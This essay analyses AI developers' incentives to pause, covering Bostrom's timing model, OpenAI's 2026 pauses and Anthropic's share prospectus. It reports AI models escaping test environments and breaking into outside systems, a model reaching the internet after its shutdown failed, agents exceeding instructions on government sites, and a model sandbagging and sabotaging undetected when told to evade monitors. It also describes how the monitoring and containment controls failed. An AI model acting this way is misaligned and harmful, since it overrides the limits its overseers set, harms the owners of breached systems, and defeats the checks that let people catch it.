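A self-interested developer would often do better to wait than to deploy immediately. Bostrom models a risk of extinction that falls as safety research advances, while about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, average life expectancy is highest if people wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%. Waiting longer lowers life expectancy, because the additional ordinary deaths outweigh the reduction in risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait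 is only about eight months.

The best launch date depends on a person's age and health. By the same formula, someone who expects to live only 15 more years does best to launch once the risk falls to about 38%, twice the level that suits the average person. Bostrom notes this conflict and says the old and sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. An ageing executive could therefore accept a risk that his younger employees would rationally refuse.

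Many people would reject Bostrom's whole approach, which counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Extinction is therefore no worse in his model than the deaths of everyone now living. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answers the point about children by saying that people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

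The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. When he allows for this, the best launch dates move later, but not by much. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then, once a system is ready, being prepared to pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage because researchers could test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. A company could pause that long on its own only if its lead were longer than the pause, and he estimated in 2026 that the leading company was ahead by a small number of months.

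## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment depends on a company being willing to stop while its rivals continue. In 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, twice halted some of its most advanced work and reported that doing so was expensive. This is the clearest evidence so far that a frontier developer (a company building the most capable AI models of its time) will stop even when stopping is expensive.

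### What OpenAI stopped

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then let these runs resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing a task well, on the newest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

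OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no dollar figure. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that experts estimated the computing used to investigate the break-ins cost between $4 million and $15 million. Automated detectors now check OpenAI's models during training and testing, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more thorough checks. OpenAI said this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. That is a smaller commitment than the one in Gan's model, where a quarter of all computing power was not enough to make the race safe.

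The first pause was also partial, since smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI held back models it had not yet begun to sell, whereas Boeing would have had to ground an aircraft that airlines were already flying.

### What the "Critical" level required

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the July break-ins.

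The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, first published in December 2023. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

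The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a "High" model is released. A model at the next level up, "Critical", needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause. In practice, work that lacks the safeguards has to wait until they are ready. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security standards, and a significant part of that work was still on hold on 18 August.

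OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can also change the rules. It once said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but the 2025 revision allowed high-risk releases with precautions, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, a policy based on a version of Grace's argument about rivals who will go ahead anyway.

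In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework again because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that dated mostly from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the changes were simply a reaction to the break-ins. The changes it announced made the rules stricter, with earlier safeguards and wider monitoring. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to set out a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules, so it was revising its rules while applying them when the Critical level first became relevant.

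### The terms of Astra's release

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. The framework allowed this because OpenAI had judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. It trained the ordinary version to refuse dangerous requests. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters were supposed to catch what the model did not refuse. OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever customers had it use tools, and could stop a task automatically.

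These limits had a commercial cost. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards would also hinder some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

The evidence that Astra was safe enough was mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests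 without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to hide things, so it does not show that Astra does so unprompted. The finding still makes the clean test result less reassuring. The system Carlsmith worries about, which passes every test, would be even harder to catch if it could also conceal its reasoning.

### The second pause

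On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, a research model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and used a public chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The procedure OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

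OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, giving up work it had already paid for.

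The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October by OpenAI's dates, but the full halt may have been shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on 25 September to halt development. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. If OpenAI had stopped only the affected run before 25 September, the full halt lasted about six days.

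OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system is meant to stop the work automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A separate control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

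These measures address September's failure, when the alarm worked but the shutdown did not. They help less if a model avoids setting off the alarm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in October that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. It had assessed the system as of 21 July, so its findings cannot show how many gaps remained after later changes. OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest that at least some did. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR was one of four outside groups that would assess its safeguards from inside the company.

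### Whether stopping was in OpenAI's interest

OpenAI had good reasons to stop in July even if it cared only about itself. The break-ins were recent and had identifiable victims, and nobody disputed that OpenAI's models were responsible. DuPont, by contrast, could expect decades of delay and doubt before anyone made it pay for polluting the water. OpenAI soon faced a Senate investigation, and members of Congress were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a second break-in could have frightened investors.

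A short, costly pause can be in the owners' interest even if it reduces risk only slightly. For a company worth $1 trillion, a pause that costs $1 billion benefits the owners if it lowers the chance of losing the company by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if they care nothing about anyone else. These figures are hypothetical, since the real cost to OpenAI is unknown.

The company's earlier conduct fits this reading. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on a government health-statistics site in Australia, and TechSpot reports that Australian authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI may not have noticed at the time. But its technical report on the July break-ins conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted the company to respond sooner.

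Self-interest after a scandal explains the slowdown on Astra less well. OpenAI held back work on that model because of test results, before the model had hurt anybody, and announced the results itself. It would have looked bad if it had ignored the threshold in its own published framework. Wanting to avoid that is still self-interest, but a useful kind, because it can take effect before anyone is hurt.

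The September pause is also better evidence of a working check than the July one. OpenAI treated the escape as proof that its safety argument was wrong, and stopped other work that relied on the same controls. Near misses made people bolder in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, and OpenAI could have reasoned that its model had merely asked a chatbot a question. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, and a developer that nobody was watching might have reacted differently.

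No government forced OpenAI to stop either time. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, although its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort to avoid releasing misaligned models legitimate.

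The more sceptical reading is that OpenAI reacted after the harm and resumed work as soon as it could. The two-week pause and the September pause lasted at most 25 days in total, whereas Gan's coordinated companies would slow down for years. A leader with the few months' lead that Bostrom estimated could have taken both pauses and stayed in first place. OpenAI has since said that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, which is also the reasoning behind the joint statement on pacing development that it signed with other companies.

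A short pause can still be valuable if the company fixes the problem in that time. OpenAI made expensive changes, and it restarted its largest run only after putting new security requirements in place in August. But another model reached the internet in September.

OpenAI will evidently stop for a danger it can see, at least for a few weeks, which is more than Boeing did between its two crashes. OceanGate also stopped using a hull with a visible crack, but it kept diving in another whose damage was harder to see. If a misaligned model behaved well until it was in wide use, its developer would have no visible warning. Of the dangers OpenAI faced in 2026, Astra's abilities were the most like this one, because they had shown up only in tests. The company delayed for less than four weeks before it judged the model safe enough to sell.

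## Anthropic's prospectus and the call for a coordinated slowdown

Most of what is known about the managers of Ford, DuPont and Merck comes from internal papers that surfaced in lawsuits and investigations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publicly warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. It sold the shares the next month and is still building more capable models.

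### What Anthropic told investors

In the most quoted sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It thought this especially likely if people misused, copied or weaponized the systems, or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

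Anthropic was more specific about the risk of losing track of what its own models do. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could spoil that research or introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports a further warning that models might work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

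Some of these risks had already materialized. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

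The company also warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. In the earlier formula, L could exceed W plus any insurance.

Anthropic also described the danger of falling behind. It told investors that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that more safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

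Anthropic has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments even if customers leave. The commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so the burden is lighter than that comparison suggests. But a company with commitments this large could go bankrupt just because a rival had a better model. Boeing's managers had a similar worry about Airbus.

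### What a risk factor proves

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the investment's main risks, known as risk factors. Investors can sue if the company misstates a material fact or leaves out one it had to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts judge whether it is material by considering both its probability and its size, as the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

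A very unlikely disaster can therefore belong in a prospectus. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin is an expected loss of $2 billion. Anthropic's lawyers could have approved the same sentence whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 25%.

Lawyers also have a reason to list too many risks, because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit and including an extra one does little harm. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but those of the quantum computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400. Courts have sometimes found a company's warnings misleading because they presented something that had already happened as hypothetical, so Anthropic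 had a legal reason to mention the break-ins.

Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI pointed out that securities law is written as though the worst outcome is financial. It expected Anthropic to recast talk of extinction as business risks, such as regulation, liability and reputational damage. Although the filing still uses the word "existential", much of it does read that way. Anthropic warned, for instance, that if its models improved too quickly for its safety measures, the resulting incidents "could adversely affect our business".

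A company's chief executive and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement that contains its prospectus. Boeing's Michael Teal could say that he had approved the stronger MCAS without knowing important facts about it, but Anthropic's leaders cannot claim ignorance of the existential risk described in their prospectus. Other evidence is needed to establish how likely they think that risk is.

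### The odds that AI leaders give

In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's description is broader than extinction. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

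In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The chief executive's range is at least as alarming as that estimate, so this case lacks the gap Feynman found between NASA's managers and engineers.

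Nobody has a reliable way to calculate these odds, and a person can give a frightening number in an interview without living as if he believed it. Amodei also objects to treating the risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that its size depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That is reasonable, but it makes his estimate harder to use, because the estimate presumably includes an assumption about how careful companies like his will be.

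If we take the range at face value, self-interest would not necessarily make Amodei stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived an early-stage cancer. In Jones's model, an AI that halved the death rate would justify a risk of at least 26.5%, just above the top of Amodei's range. If AI only raised incomes, the limit would be 4.9% in Jones's middle case, and the risk Amodei estimates would be too high to accept. His estimate is also for AI as a whole. Anthropic adds only part of that risk, and he may believe that the company reduces the total.

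### The founders' money and votes

Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the new investors bought only about 5% of the company. Existing shareholders supplied 2.4% of the shares on offer, worth about $2 billion. They did not cash out on a large scale, as the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had, though they may sell more later.

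A 1% stake in a $2 trillion company is worth $20 billion. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with that stake who kept the pledge would have $4 billion left. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation, but someone who plans to give away $16 billion still has a reason to want the shares to do well.

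According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders' control therefore does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The public could buy only one of the five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

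This arrangement protects the founders both from investors who want them to spend less on safety and from investors who become frightened and want them to stop. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over whether the directors have struck that balance, so other people who might die in a catastrophe cannot.

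### What Anthropic has held back

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations in a programme called Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected that within six to twelve months many other companies might have equally capable models and might release them without similar safeguards. Limiting access to its own model could give defenders a head start but could not prevent other companies from building such models.

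Anthropic's record on promises to pause is weaker. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Many readers, and apparently some employees, understood it as a commitment to stop if the safeguards were not ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, points out that the original text only implied a pause. The text also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

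In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a broader complaint that Anthropic quietly dropped several commitments, including commitments to plan for pauses and to define the next danger level before training models at the current one. Each of these changes made it easier for Anthropic to continue developing its models, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company was worth more each time, though a company can have good reasons to change rules it wrote before it understood the technology.

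Anthropic then began calling for all developers to slow down. In June 2026 it offered to slow its own work if other developers verifiably did the same. In July staff from several laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei repeated the phrase in September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably.

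A company with no intention of slowing down could also make an offer like the one in June, because it would not have to slow down if the others refused. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. This was slightly too pessimistic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to areas such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

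Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause in July, which followed break-ins at other companies. But Anthropic gave up fairly little, since it kept selling its existing models and had raised about $79 billion less than two weeks earlier. A six-week delay would not erase a lead of a few months, though several such delays might.

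In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He asked for laws that would require outside testing and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He also wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies.

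Those evaluators matter because nobody can rely on a mutual slowdown without a way to check on rivals. Karpf doubts they would be enough. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators with bank examiners, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

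### Why the company continues

Amodei argues that a careful company should be among the leaders because, if Anthropic stayed out, less cautious companies or authoritarian governments would build the technology instead. By staying in, Anthropic hopes to show that safety can be good business and so make its rivals compete on it, which he calls a "race to the top".

If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic quits and 18% if it continues, then the risk Anthropic adds in the earlier deployment formula is negative, and he should continue even if he earns nothing from it. Among about 8 billion people, that difference amounts to 160 million expected lives. But if Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry, the chance of catastrophe if it continues might be 22%, and by the same reasoning he should stop. Events will not easily prove him wrong, because nobody can observe the world in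 which Anthropic quit. The belief that continuing lowers the risk is also very convenient for a man whose company is worth $2 trillion, and the leaders of other AI companies can tell themselves the same thing.

There is decent evidence that he is sincere about the danger. He was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, when he had much less to gain from talking about them. Merck's scientists, by contrast, adopted their comforting theory about naproxen only after the heart attacks gave them a motive to believe it.

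Competition could keep Anthropic developing AI even if Amodei is wrong that the company is a good influence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. This fits the appeals for a joint slowdown and the escape clause in the scaling policy, but fits the six-week delay less well, since a player in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never slow down alone. Anthropic is probably willing to accept a small competitive loss for safety but not a large one.

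Others see the warnings partly as marketing. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing how seriously it takes safety, and warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement". Karpf notes that the company was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion while it warned about a commercial race to the bottom.

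Marketing cannot explain everything, however. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that it could lose customers over the dispute. The dispute was not about extinction, but it shows the company giving up business over a stated principle. A researcher also resigned shortly before a share sale and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which a marketing department would not have wanted.

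The best explanation for the sentence in the prospectus is that Anthropic was protecting itself legally. Its chief executive had already publicly given odds of 10% or more, so leaving the danger out would have invited lawsuits. This legal motive does not explain why he gave the odds.

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are overblown. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and Amodei complains that people accuse him of hype and "doomerism". If these critics are right, Anthropic's leaders have overestimated the danger, whereas Rush underestimated it, and their conduct is less alarming than their warnings suggest. But their conduct would still reflect on their character, because they went ahead while believing the danger was real.

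Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that the prospectus mentions existential risk too briefly, treats misaligned models as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he criticizes Amodei for asserting that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti objects that the filing offers little to people who own no shares, and proposes a second prospectus covering risks to the public.

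Mowshowitz is right that the tone is mild for a company whose leader has given such odds. A buyer who read only the prospectus could reasonably guess that the danger was remote. But the investors who paid $111.50 a share could also have read Amodei's figures in the newspapers. Like the small shareholders in the earlier example, they may have reasoned that refusing to buy would not make them any safer.

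### The lawsuit that cites the warnings

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

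The suit differs from the cases against Ford and Merck because the plaintiffs are trying to prevent a harm instead of collecting damages for one. Under California's unfair competition law, a court can order a business to stop a practice without proof that the business meant to hurt anyone. The power to stop a practice matters for extinction because damages could never deter it. But the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that building these models is unlawful or unfair. The leaders' warnings show that they recognized a danger, which is one part of recklessness, but not that the risk is unjustified. The companies can answer that the government also knows about the risk and has not forbidden the work.

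The suit could also discourage candour, as the fear of lawsuits did at DuPont. If a court used Amodei's estimates against Anthropic, lawyers at other AI companies would probably advise their chief executives to stop giving such estimates. Governments could reduce that problem by requiring every developer to report its estimate of the risk and the evidence behind it, so a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.
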